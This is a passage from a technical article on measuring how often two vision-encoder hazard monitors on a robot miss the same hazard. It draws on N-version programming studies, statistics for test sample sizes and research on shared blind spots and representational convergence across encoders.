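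Investigators need the raw video or an exact residual, because a picture rebuilt from a lossy channel may contain details that the decoder filled in and that may not have been in the original. A system that records only when the monitor raises an alarm will lose footage of the hazards the monitor missed. A better arrangement continuously buffers the last few minutes of video and saves them after any collision, emergency stop or human intervention.

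The automatic detector can also help select footage. A threshold that would stop the robot far too often may be acceptable if it only marks short clips for someone to watch at the end of the day. Some of those clips will show cables that the robot happened to avoid. Reviewers can label these clips, recreate the scenes as test pairs and add the clips to the classifier's training set, so that the next robot can recognise the hazard before it reaches the door.

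## Estimating how often two encoders miss the same hazard

A second encoder or a side channel is useful only for hazards that the first monitor misses. The builder therefore needs to estimate how often both monitors miss the same hazard, called a joint miss. The calculations below assume that the robot stops if either monitor raises an alarm, so it hits the cable only after a joint miss.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

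Suppose monitors A and B each miss 5% of hazards. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by A doesn't change the chance of a miss by B, then both miss one hazard in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Adding B then cuts the miss rate by a factor of 20.

To allow for dependence, score each monitor 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and let φ be the ordinary correlation between the two scores. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same hazards. If both miss a fraction p of hazards, the covariance of the scores is the joint miss rate minus p², and each score has variance p(1−p), so

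joint miss rate = p² + φp(1−p).

| φ | Joint miss rate at p = 0.05 | Improvement over one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 20-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.0073 | 6.9-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.0120 | 4.2-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.0215 | 2.3-fold |
| 1 | 0.0500 | None |

Even a weak correlation between the monitors' misses removes most of the benefit of adding a second monitor. The improvement is p divided by the joint miss rate, or 1/(φ + p(1−φ)), which can never exceed 1/φ. At φ = 0.4 the limit is 2.5-fold, however good the monitors are. If each missed one hazard in 1,000, an engineer who assumed independence would expect both to miss one in a million, but they would actually both miss about one in 2,500.

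When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = p_A p_B + φ√[p_A(1−p_A) p_B(1−p_B)],

and φ becomes harder to interpret. Suppose A misses 2% of hazards, B misses 20%, and B misses everything that A misses. B then adds nothing to A, yet φ is only 0.29. A builder should compare the joint miss rate with the better monitor's own miss rate, and not rely on φ alone.

### Why separately built monitors miss the same hazards

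The theory comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Its supporters hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that working separately doesn't make the versions' failures independent, even if the teams share nothing.

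Their model uses a function θ(x), the chance that a randomly built version fails on case x. Here, a version is a monitor produced by some method of choosing the data, training the encoder and setting the alarm, and x is a particular hazard, such as a grey cable in front of a grey wall. If that method produced a thousand monitors and 300 of them missed the cable, θ(x) would be about 0.3.

Now build two monitors separately by the same method. On a given hazard x, they both miss with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all hazards gives

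joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the two encoders' misses were independent, both would miss the same hazard at a rate of E[θ]². The actual rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to detect.

Suppose θ is 0.5 for a tenth of hazards and 0 for the rest. Each monitor misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of hazards on average. Both miss 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times the rate under independence, which gives φ = 0.47 in the earlier formula. The misses are correlated even though the monitors didn't influence each other, because any hazard A misses must belong to the tenth with θ = 0.5, and B misses half of those.

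The effect doesn't require any case to be very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of the versions to fail, and an average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, it takes seventeen versions to reach that target.

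These formulas describe an average over all the pairs a method could produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, show that a particular pair's joint failure rate is the product of its two failure rates plus the covariance of its actual failures. This is the same formula as the one with φ. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect φ to be positive, but a builder has to measure its size.

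### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the joint rate is

E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the hazards that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two methods then miss the same hazard less often than they would if their misses were independent.

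For example, suppose method A produces monitors that miss half of all thin cables and nothing else, and thin cables are a tenth of the hazards. Method B's monitors also miss half of some tenth of the hazards. The joint miss rate depends on which tenth it is:

- If B's hard cases are the same thin cables, the covariance is 0.0225 and the joint rate is 0.025.
- If B's hard cases are cables in front of dark walls, and a tenth of those are thin, the covariance is 0 and the joint rate is 0.0025.
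- If B's hard cases are cables in front of dark walls, and none of those are thin, the covariance is −0.0025 and there are no joint misses.

Every monitor in this example misses 5% of hazards, so comparing miss rates would not distinguish the three cases. The formal argument for deliberately choosing encoders with different invariances is that retraining the same encoder leaves the difficulty function unchanged, while a different training objective or input resolution may change it.

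Littlewood and colleagues, however, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Some causes of difficulty, such as poor light, also remain whatever the training objective. But a mixed pair can help even if the covariance isn't negative. If two monitors built by method A would have the same joint miss rate as two built by method B, one of each will have a lower rate, unless θA and θB are identical, in which case the rate will be the same.

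A weak method can be a poor complement to A even if most of its misses are hazards that A catches. Suppose B misses 60% of the thin cables and 30% of all other hazards. About four-fifths of B's misses are hazards that A always catches, but A and B still both miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of all hazards, compared with 2.5% for two monitors built by method A.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

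*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project.

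Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a common teacher can't explain the shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles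 themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order.

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its inventors, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the work a small class project with too little testing and no proper development discipline. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

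Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns failures on the same input. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused failures on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ. Their strongest evidence was a NASA-led study in which one of their critics, John Kelly, had taken part. It covered 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

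Neither side's evidence showed that extra versions are useless. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the programs' failures were not independent for this problem, and that reliability estimates that assume independence could be too optimistic.

Two recent experiments replaced the students with AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many had made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. In 158 pairs of programs written by different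 agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs from different suppliers' agents and in different programming languages often shared the same fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from one language model with programs from several. They measured the improvement from a majority vote as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. For groups of five programs, the share was 24% when one model wrote them all and 44% when the group included different models. This agrees with Littlewood and Miller's argument, although the mixed groups still achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

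These figures come from programs rather than encoders, so they should not be used in a robot's safety calculation. The models themselves apply to anything that can miss a case, provided some cases are harder than others. Even correlations measured between vision encoders may not hold for a particular robot's hazards.

### Counting joint misses by hazard type

The builder can measure the joint miss rate by running both monitors on the same hazard episodes. An episode is one approach to one hazard, from the moment it comes into view until it is too late to stop. A monitor misses the hazard if it raises no alarm in that time. Both monitors should use the thresholds they will have in service, because raising a threshold to reduce false alarms also changes which hazards the monitor misses.

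The table shows invented results for three types of hazard. The last column is the number of joint misses expected if A and B miss hazards independently, which is A's misses times B's misses divided by the number of episodes.

| Hazard type | Episodes | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, light wall | 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cable, dark wall | 400 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
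| Box on the floor | 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All | 1,200 | 48 | 48 | 20 | 1.9 |

Every joint miss involved a cable in front of a dark wall. The joint miss rate for those scenes is 5%, which the 1.7% in the bottom row understates. The monitor needs better lighting or another sensor for dark walls, and the builder can test possible fixes on those scenes first.

The types also show where the dependence comes from. If misses were independent within each type, there would still be about 4.1 joint misses in total, more than twice the 1.9 in the bottom row. The increase from 1.9 to 4.1 comes from dark walls being harder for both monitors. The remaining 16 or so joint misses come from differences among the dark-wall scenes, such as the thickness of the cable.

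A significance test can check whether an excess of joint misses is larger than chance would explain. Nogueira and colleagues use a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the joint misses exceed the expected number, which is 8.9 for the dark walls. The z-score equals φ√(T−1), where T is the number of episodes, so it grows with the size of the test even if the correlation stays the same. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, but there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which may account for much of the difference. The builder should therefore compare hazard types by their joint miss rates. When the expected count is close to zero, as it is for the light walls, the normal approximation is poor and an exact test is safer. Shape of Code makes the same point about Knight and Leveson's statistics, though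 the excess there was too large for the approximation to matter.

The overall rate also depends on how often the robot meets each type. Dark walls account for a third of the episodes in the table. If they make up only a tenth of the hazards in the real building, the estimated joint miss rate there is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. The rate for each type can be reused in another building if the scenes of that type are similar, but the overall rate must be recalculated for that building's mix of types.

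### How many hazards to test

Suppose the test finds no joint misses in n episodes. If the true joint miss rate were q, the chance of this would be (1−q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the builder needs enough episodes to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−q).

For q = 0.0025, n is 1,197. The quick approximation 3/q gives 1,200. If the builder finds one joint miss in the test, supporting the same claim takes about 1,900 episodes, and if the builder finds two, it takes about 2,500.

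Stricter claims require many more trials. According to Littlewood and colleagues, supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and a rate of 0.0001 takes about 46,000. They report that the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed a test of this kind, but few robot builders could stage that many hazards.

The episode counts apply to each claim separately. In the table above, 400 episodes of cables in front of light walls produced no joint misses, which shows only that the joint-miss rate for that type is below about 0.75%. Showing a rate below 0.25% for each of the three types would take 1,197 episodes of each, or 3,591 in all.

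A good pair of monitors can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the true joint miss rate is 0.001, well below the 0.0025 limit, the pair has only a 30% chance of getting through 1,197 episodes without a joint miss. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 1 in 11,000. Two independent monitors that each miss 5% of hazards have a joint miss rate of exactly 0.0025, so they would pass only 5% of the time. A builder who needs to show that the joint miss rate is within 0.0025 must either aim for a much lower rate or plan a longer test that allows for a few joint misses.

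Multiplying two monitors' miss rates from a small test gives their joint miss rate only if the misses are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for systems with extremely low failure rates. A small test can still reveal early on a pair that often misses the same hazards. If each monitor misses 5% of hazards and φ is 0.4, 200 episodes have about a 99% chance of containing at least one joint miss.

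These calculations all assume that the episodes are independent samples of the hazards the robot will meet. Thirty frames from one approach count as one episode, and a thousand approaches to the same cable provide little evidence about other cables. Littlewood and colleagues also advise treating a program as new after every repair. By the same rule, retraining one of a monitor's encoders or changing a threshold resets the count of successful episodes to zero.

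### Hazards found with one of the encoders

Searching for hazards with the encoders already in use can ruin the estimate, though builders may be tempted to do it because hazards are rare. Suppose a building contains 10,000 hazards, each monitor misses 500 of them, and both miss 215, so φ is again 0.4. The table shows what a test would find with different selections of those hazards.

| Hazards in the test set | Number | Share that B misses | Share that both miss |
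|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 10,000 | 5.0% | 2.15% |
| Those that A missed | 500 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Those that A flagged | 9,500 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Those that A or B flagged | 9,785 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Those that A missed and B flagged | 285 | 0% | 0% |

If a robot saves video only when monitor A raises an alarm, the saved hazards cannot include a joint miss, because A caught all of them. Saving video when either monitor raises an alarm has the same problem, because it leaves out the 215 hazards that both monitors missed. The 9,785 hazards saved this way are far more than the sample-size formula requires, and a builder who applied the formula to them would conclude that the joint miss rate was below 0.04%, when it is actually 2.15%.

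Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between what two searches found to estimate how many cases both missed. Here this would give 285 × 285 / 9,215, or about 9 missed hazards rather than 215. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is in doubt here.

Searching for scenes that A confuses and B separates produces the set in the bottom row, which makes B appear to catch everything A misses. The CLIP-blind pairs described earlier are biased towards DINOv2 in this way, since a pair was included only if DINOv2 separated it. Such a set is useful for showing what A misses, but it can't show how often B misses the same things.

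The hazards that A missed are more useful, provided they are a fair sample of all of A's misses. In the table, B misses 43% of them. If a separate, representative test shows that A misses 5% of hazards, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.43 = 2.15%, which is correct. This can save a lot of work, because B has to run only on the hazards A missed. But the 43% alone would make B look far worse than it is, since B misses only 5% of hazards overall.

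The best protection is to choose the hazards before running either monitor on them. People can stage these hazards by hanging cables and placing boxes according to a plan based on accident records and a survey of the building. Staging also avoids a problem with old video, where the people labelling the frames may overlook a faint cable and so leave it out of the count, even though both encoders would probably find it hard to detect too.

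Knight and Leveson took a similar precaution by giving each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set would have filtered out some of the shared faults they wanted to count. Nogueira and colleagues used a language model to help write their tests and left that model out of the comparison.

Repairs can bias later estimates too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If a builder retrains both encoders on the same 200 photographs of missed cables, both may learn to catch those cables but still miss kinds that the photographs don't show. Each encoder's miss rate will fall, but φ may rise, so the builder needs a new set of hazards to measure how much the joint miss rate has improved.

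## How often differently trained encoders share blind spots

The benefit of a second encoder depends on φ, the correlation between the two monitors' misses. None of the studies below measured φ for hazards in a robot's path. The closest evidence comes from studies of image classifiers and medical images, where encoders with different training made different mistakes, though the mistakes were not independent. Other studies compare what two encoders ignore or how they arrange ordinary images, which is harder to turn into a miss rate.

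### The mistakes of 82 image classifiers

The main early evidence for diversity comes from Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. Research at the time suggested that accurate classifiers made much the same mistakes whatever their training. The team collected 82 models, took an ordinary ResNet-50 as the base, and grouped the others by how far their training departed from it:

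1. The same training from a new random start
2. Different training settings, such as the learning rate
3. A different architecture
4. A different objective on the same images
5. A different and usually much larger dataset

Most comparisons used only models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that one model being much stronger than the other couldn't explain the results. The study measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. This share rose as the models' training differed more, from only a different random initialization to different datasets.

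If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and error inconsistency d, both are wrong on a fraction (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2 of the images. For two models that are each wrong on 24% of images, d is 0 if they are wrong on the same images. If their errors are independent, d is 36.5% and both are wrong on 5.8% of images.

The best-known result combined the ResNet-50, which was 76.5% accurate, with ALIGN, a contrastive model trained on a separate, much larger dataset, which was 75.5% accurate. Together they reached 83.4%, leaving 16.6% of images wrong. That is almost three times the 5.8% that both models would get wrong if their errors were independent. But the 16.6% includes some images that one model got right, so it is roughly an upper limit on how often both were wrong, and φ was probably no higher than about 0.6.

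The two kinds of training also led to different strengths. A CLIP model did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Combining half of each model's features, with the total length unchanged, gave a linear classifier better results than using all the features of either model, so each encoder had kept something useful that the other lacked.

However, only two of the 82 models changed the objective alone, while twelve changed the dataset, and the largest differences tended to come from models that changed both. The study is better evidence for pairing encoders trained on different images than for pairing encoders with different objectives.

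### Failures on the same medical images

Later work gives a more mixed picture. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 11 frozen encoders, including versions of DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and ResNet, on five tasks that require outlining a target in a medical image. For each encoder, they trained a small readout four times from different random starts. They scored every outline by its Dice coefficient, which is 0 when the outline misses the target entirely and 1 when it matches exactly. They correlated the scores of pairs of readouts across the test images. A correlation of 1 means both readouts do well and badly on the same images.

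| Target | Same encoder, retrained readout | Same architecture, different pretraining | Different encoders of any architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyp | 0.981 | 0.774 | 0.675 |
| Heart chamber | 0.993 | 0.779 | 0.638 |
| Brain tumour | 0.988 | 0.709 | 0.587 |
| Optic cup | 0.960 | 0.358 | 0.310 |
| Optic disc | 0.971 | 0.242 | 0.230 |

The first two columns cover five transformers of similar size. Retraining the readout barely changed the correlation. Different pretraining lowered it a great deal on the two eye tasks, but much less on the other three. The same encoders were fairly diverse on one task and fairly redundant on another, so a correlation measured on one type of hazard is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

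Choi and colleagues also counted an outline as a failure if its score fell in roughly the lowest third, and calculated how many independent members a pool of M encoders was worth:

effective size = M / [1 + (M − 1)φ̄],

where φ̄ is the average correlation between the members' failures. Depending on the task, pools of four different encoders were worth between 1.56 and 2.92 independent members on average, which corresponds to a φ̄ of roughly 0.5 to 0.1. If those values held for two monitors that each miss 5% of hazards, adding the second would cut misses by a factor of somewhere between two and seven. They may not hold, because a failure here was one of the worst third of cases, and a good monitor's misses are much rarer.

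The correlation between different encoders stayed high or rose with larger readouts or fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the effective size. A builder who fine-tunes two encoders on the same robot footage should therefore measure φ again afterwards.

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

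### Inputs that one model treats as identical

Correlated failures don't show whether the encoders ignored the same details or whether something later in the system went wrong. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, introduced a more direct test, called STIR:

1. Take an image x and compute its latent in the first model, m₁(x).
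2. Start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until the new image, x′, has almost the same latent, m₁(x′) ≈ m₁(x).
3. Pass both images through the second model, m₂.
4. Repeat this for many images and measure how similar m₂'s latents for the new images are to its latents for the originals.

The similarity score in the last step is CKA, which is near 1 when two sets of latents have the same overall arrangement. A STIR score near 1 means that m₂ also ignores the changes that m₁ ignores. The STIR score depends on which model comes first. For example, a model that gives every input the same latent shares all the invariances of any other model, but the other model may not share all of its invariances.

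The team trained pairs of ResNet-18s from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes so that the model learns to ignore such alterations.

| Training of the two models | CKA on ordinary images | STIR in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
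| Both adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 |

The models in the top row arranged ordinary images in almost the same way, but each responded to many changes that the other ignored. Retraining alone therefore alters some invariances, though this gives no reason to expect it to alter those that the objective rewards. In the middle row, the objective rewarded both models for ignoring the same alterations, which made their invariances much more alike. Two encoders trained to ignore the same blur may likewise share that invariance.

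Nanda and colleagues also searched for images on which the two models differ most, by adjusting x′ to keep m₁'s latent fixed while pushing m₂'s latent away. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained one, so each model could separate some images that the other confused. But these images were artificial, and finding them doesn't show that either model would detect a cable that the other lost.

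### Metamers shown to people and other models

Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if a person can't tell them apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image or sound. They kept a metamer only if this match was far closer than the match between random pairs of natural stimuli, and if the model assigned the metamer to the same class as the original.

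People then tried to sort the visual metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which resembled the original images. Their accuracy on metamers from late layers fell close to chance for all ten standard networks in the main experiments, and many of these metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to the other models. Metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to 28 other vision models. Across all models and layers, people and other models tended to fail to recognise the same metamers. The team concluded that each model has invariances of its own, in addition to those its task requires.

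Adversarial training made a model's metamers easier for other models to recognise, probably because it removed some of the invariances peculiar to that model. That would be an improvement even though it makes models more alike, because two encoders with few blind spots, most of them shared, can both miss fewer of the same hazards than two with many separate ones.

Speech models recognised metamers from another, ordinary speech model more easily than vision models recognised metamers from the ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues suggest this may be because all the speech models began with the same fixed simulation of the ear. Shared cameras and image resizing could have a similar effect on vision encoders, since both also come before any learned layer.

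### How a large shared blind spot can stay hidden

These results favour diversity, but they can't rule out a large shared blind spot. A 224×224 image has 150,528 pixel values. When the image changes slightly, a latent of 192 numbers can respond to at most 192 independent patterns of change. Two such encoders can respond to at most 384 between them, so at least 150,144 independent patterns change neither latent.

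Even if two encoders share most of what they ignore, a random pattern that the first ignores will almost certainly change the second's latent, because it will contain a little of something the second detects. STIR and metamers sample changes in much this way, starting from noise, so they can find clear differences between such encoders. Most of the patterns that both ignore would look like faint noise and don't matter, but the builder needs to know whether any of them looks like a hazard, such as a cable.

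A better way to find shared blind spots is to search for changes that several models all ignore. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted one image so that several models would represent it as they did the original, taking ten steps for each model in turn. Images matched at late layers of four convolutional networks usually kept the main object recognisable, but those matched at late layers of four transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. This suggests that the transformers shared important invariances, although the search may have worked less well for them. All the models were supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet, so the study did not compare different training objectives.

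A builder could restrict such a search to realistic hazards. Let x be a clear doorway and x_c the same doorway with a rendered cable whose position, thickness and brightness are given by c. The program looks for the cable that minimises

maxᵢ ‖fᵢ(x_c) − fᵢ(x)‖ / σᵢ,

where fᵢ is the i-th encoder and σᵢ is the ordinary variation of its latent for an unchanged scene. A minimum well below 1 points to a cable that every encoder may have lost, and the tester can hang a real one like it and run the monitor. A high minimum is reassuring for that doorway, provided the search was thorough.

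### The Platonic hypothesis and its revision

The strongest general argument against relying on differently trained encoders is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture, objective and type of data. If they do, choosing encoders with different training might become less useful as encoders improve.

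Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual comparisons overstate the similarity between models for two reasons. Long latents can look similar by chance when there are few images to compare. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper models more opportunities to match by chance.

To correct for both, the team shuffled one model's latents so that they no longer matched their inputs, then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and set τ to the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. For instance, if τ is 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

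They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, similarity measured by CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. For neighbour agreement, the average share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

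*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are. To measure global agreement, the researchers linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement also increased with capability after the correction. Agreement weakened at both scales when they also required the distances to match.

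Theory also doesn't settle whether JEPA encoders share blind spots. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) examines a proof that JEPA encoders converge up to a rotation. Li shows that two encoders can both be optimal and have nothing in common in one idealised case, where both observations in every training pair fully reveal the same state of the world.

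A small example shows what this could mean for a hazard. Take three equally common states and two encoders that output one number each:

| State | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clear doorway | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Doorway with a cable | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| Closed door | 0 | −1.41 |

Both outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as the penalty against collapse requires. Both encoders also give matching observations the same number, so their prediction error is zero. The two encoders therefore have the same loss, but the second is blind to the cable. Real training departs from this ideal case, and the result doesn't show how often such differences arise.

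### World models built on four kinds of encoder

The hypothesis might apply more strongly to world models, because they all have to predict the same events. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), using frozen DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet-18 encoders. They attached the same type of six-layer transformer predictor to each encoder and trained the predictors in five simulated environments: two navigation tasks, a block to push, a rope and a pile of granules.

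The study used the small DINOv2 model after ten rounds of training as the reference, because it planned best overall. At intervals during training, the study measured neighbour agreement between the internal states of the reference model's predictor and those of the other predictors. It averaged the result over layers, which avoids the bias from picking the best match.

The larger DINOv2 models agreed most with the reference from the start. SigLIP and MAE agreed less at first, but their agreement rose in most environments. ResNet's agreement stayed near its low starting level. The pattern was broadly the same with SigLIP or MAE as the reference, and it persisted when training continued to about 50 rounds, although agreement sometimes fell along the way.

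To check whether the predictors had simply inherited an existing similarity between the encoders, the team also compared the encoders' own latents. These already agreed to some extent, but agreement usually dropped after the first round of predictor training and often rose again by the tenth, especially among the transformer-based encoders. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over the same period. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some of the later agreement.

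The reason for ResNet's low agreement with the reference is less certain. It was the only convolutional encoder, but also the weakest planner in four of the five environments. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was also low in one maze where ResNet succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more than the larger DINOv2 models.

The team then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapters around the join and measured how often the combined model reached its goal.

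| First three layers | Last three layers | Point maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In the point maze, every combination kept most of the original models' success, which was 88% for MAE and 100% for the other two. In the task with a wall, the combinations that began with MAE almost never succeeded, although the complete MAE model succeeded 56% of the time. The predictors therefore held partly interchangeable information, to a degree that depended on the task and on which model came first.

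This convergence took place in the predictors. The encoders were frozen, so training could not change whether they kept or discarded a cable. Training could still increase joint misses, because a prediction-error alarm also misses a hazard that the predictor predicts, and two predictors that have learned similar dynamics may predict the same cable.

### Why similar geometry does not settle the question

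All of these convergence results come from ordinary scenes, and an encoder can lose a rare detail without changing how it arranges those scenes. For example, suppose one encoder loses cables, and a second has the same latent plus one number that is 0 in scenes without a cable and 1 in scenes with one. On a test set without cables, the two encoders agree perfectly by every measure of similarity, but the second separates every cable scene from the same scene without the cable.

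Two encoders can also share a blind spot even when their representations differ. One might keep only the colours in a scene and the other only the positions of large objects. Their nearest neighbours would rarely match, but both would miss the cable.

Adding a few cables to the test set barely helps. If one scene in a thousand contains a cable, its list of neighbours accounts for only 0.1% of the neighbour-agreement score. High agreement on that scene could even be a bad sign. If both encoders had lost the cable, both would put the blocked doorway right next to the same doorway without the cable, and so they would agree about its nearest neighbour.

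Nanda and colleagues explain that testing for an invariance requires changing the input, whereas similarity scores are computed on a fixed set of images. Running both encoders on the same paired scenes includes that change, so it is more informative about shared blind spots than any measure of the encoders' overall similarity.

### Causes that a new objective leaves in place

Two encoders can also share a blind spot because of something that has nothing to do with their objectives.

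| Shared cause | What both encoders may lose | What would have to differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same camera | Anything dark, hidden or out of view | The viewpoint or type of sensor |
| The same input resolution | Objects too thin to survive the shrinking | The image size, or a crop from the full frame |
| The same patch size | Fine patterns within each patch | The patch size or the architecture |
| Similar web data | Objects and arrangements that people rarely photograph | The source of the training images |
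| Training videos without hazards | Differences that never helped in training | The footage, by adding staged hazards |

The patch size matters because a vision transformer's first step can discard information. The small DINOv2 turns each patch of 14×14 pixels, or 588 colour values, into 384 numbers, so it loses at least 204 independent patterns per patch, whatever the training objective. Training influences which patterns are lost, and later layers can't recover them.

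Comparisons between encoders can easily miss a loss of resolution that all the encoders share. Choi and colleagues shrank every medical image to 224×224 pixels, along with the correct outlines used for scoring. Details too fine to survive the shrinking were lost from the outlines too, so encoders weren't penalized for missing them.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) provides direct evidence that training data can give different architectures the same weakness. The study altered ImageNet so that a photograph's JPEG processing was correlated with what it showed. A ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer all became more sensitive to the processing. An encoder that relies on such traces could behave differently when the robot's camera changes, and a second encoder trained on the same images might fail in the same way.

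Encoders of different sizes from the same supplier may or may not share blind spots. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested where in a grid vision-language models make mistakes. In the Qwen3-VL family, the main blind spots were in the same places across model sizes. In the InternVL family, the small and large vision encoders had different blind spots even before they were connected to a language model.

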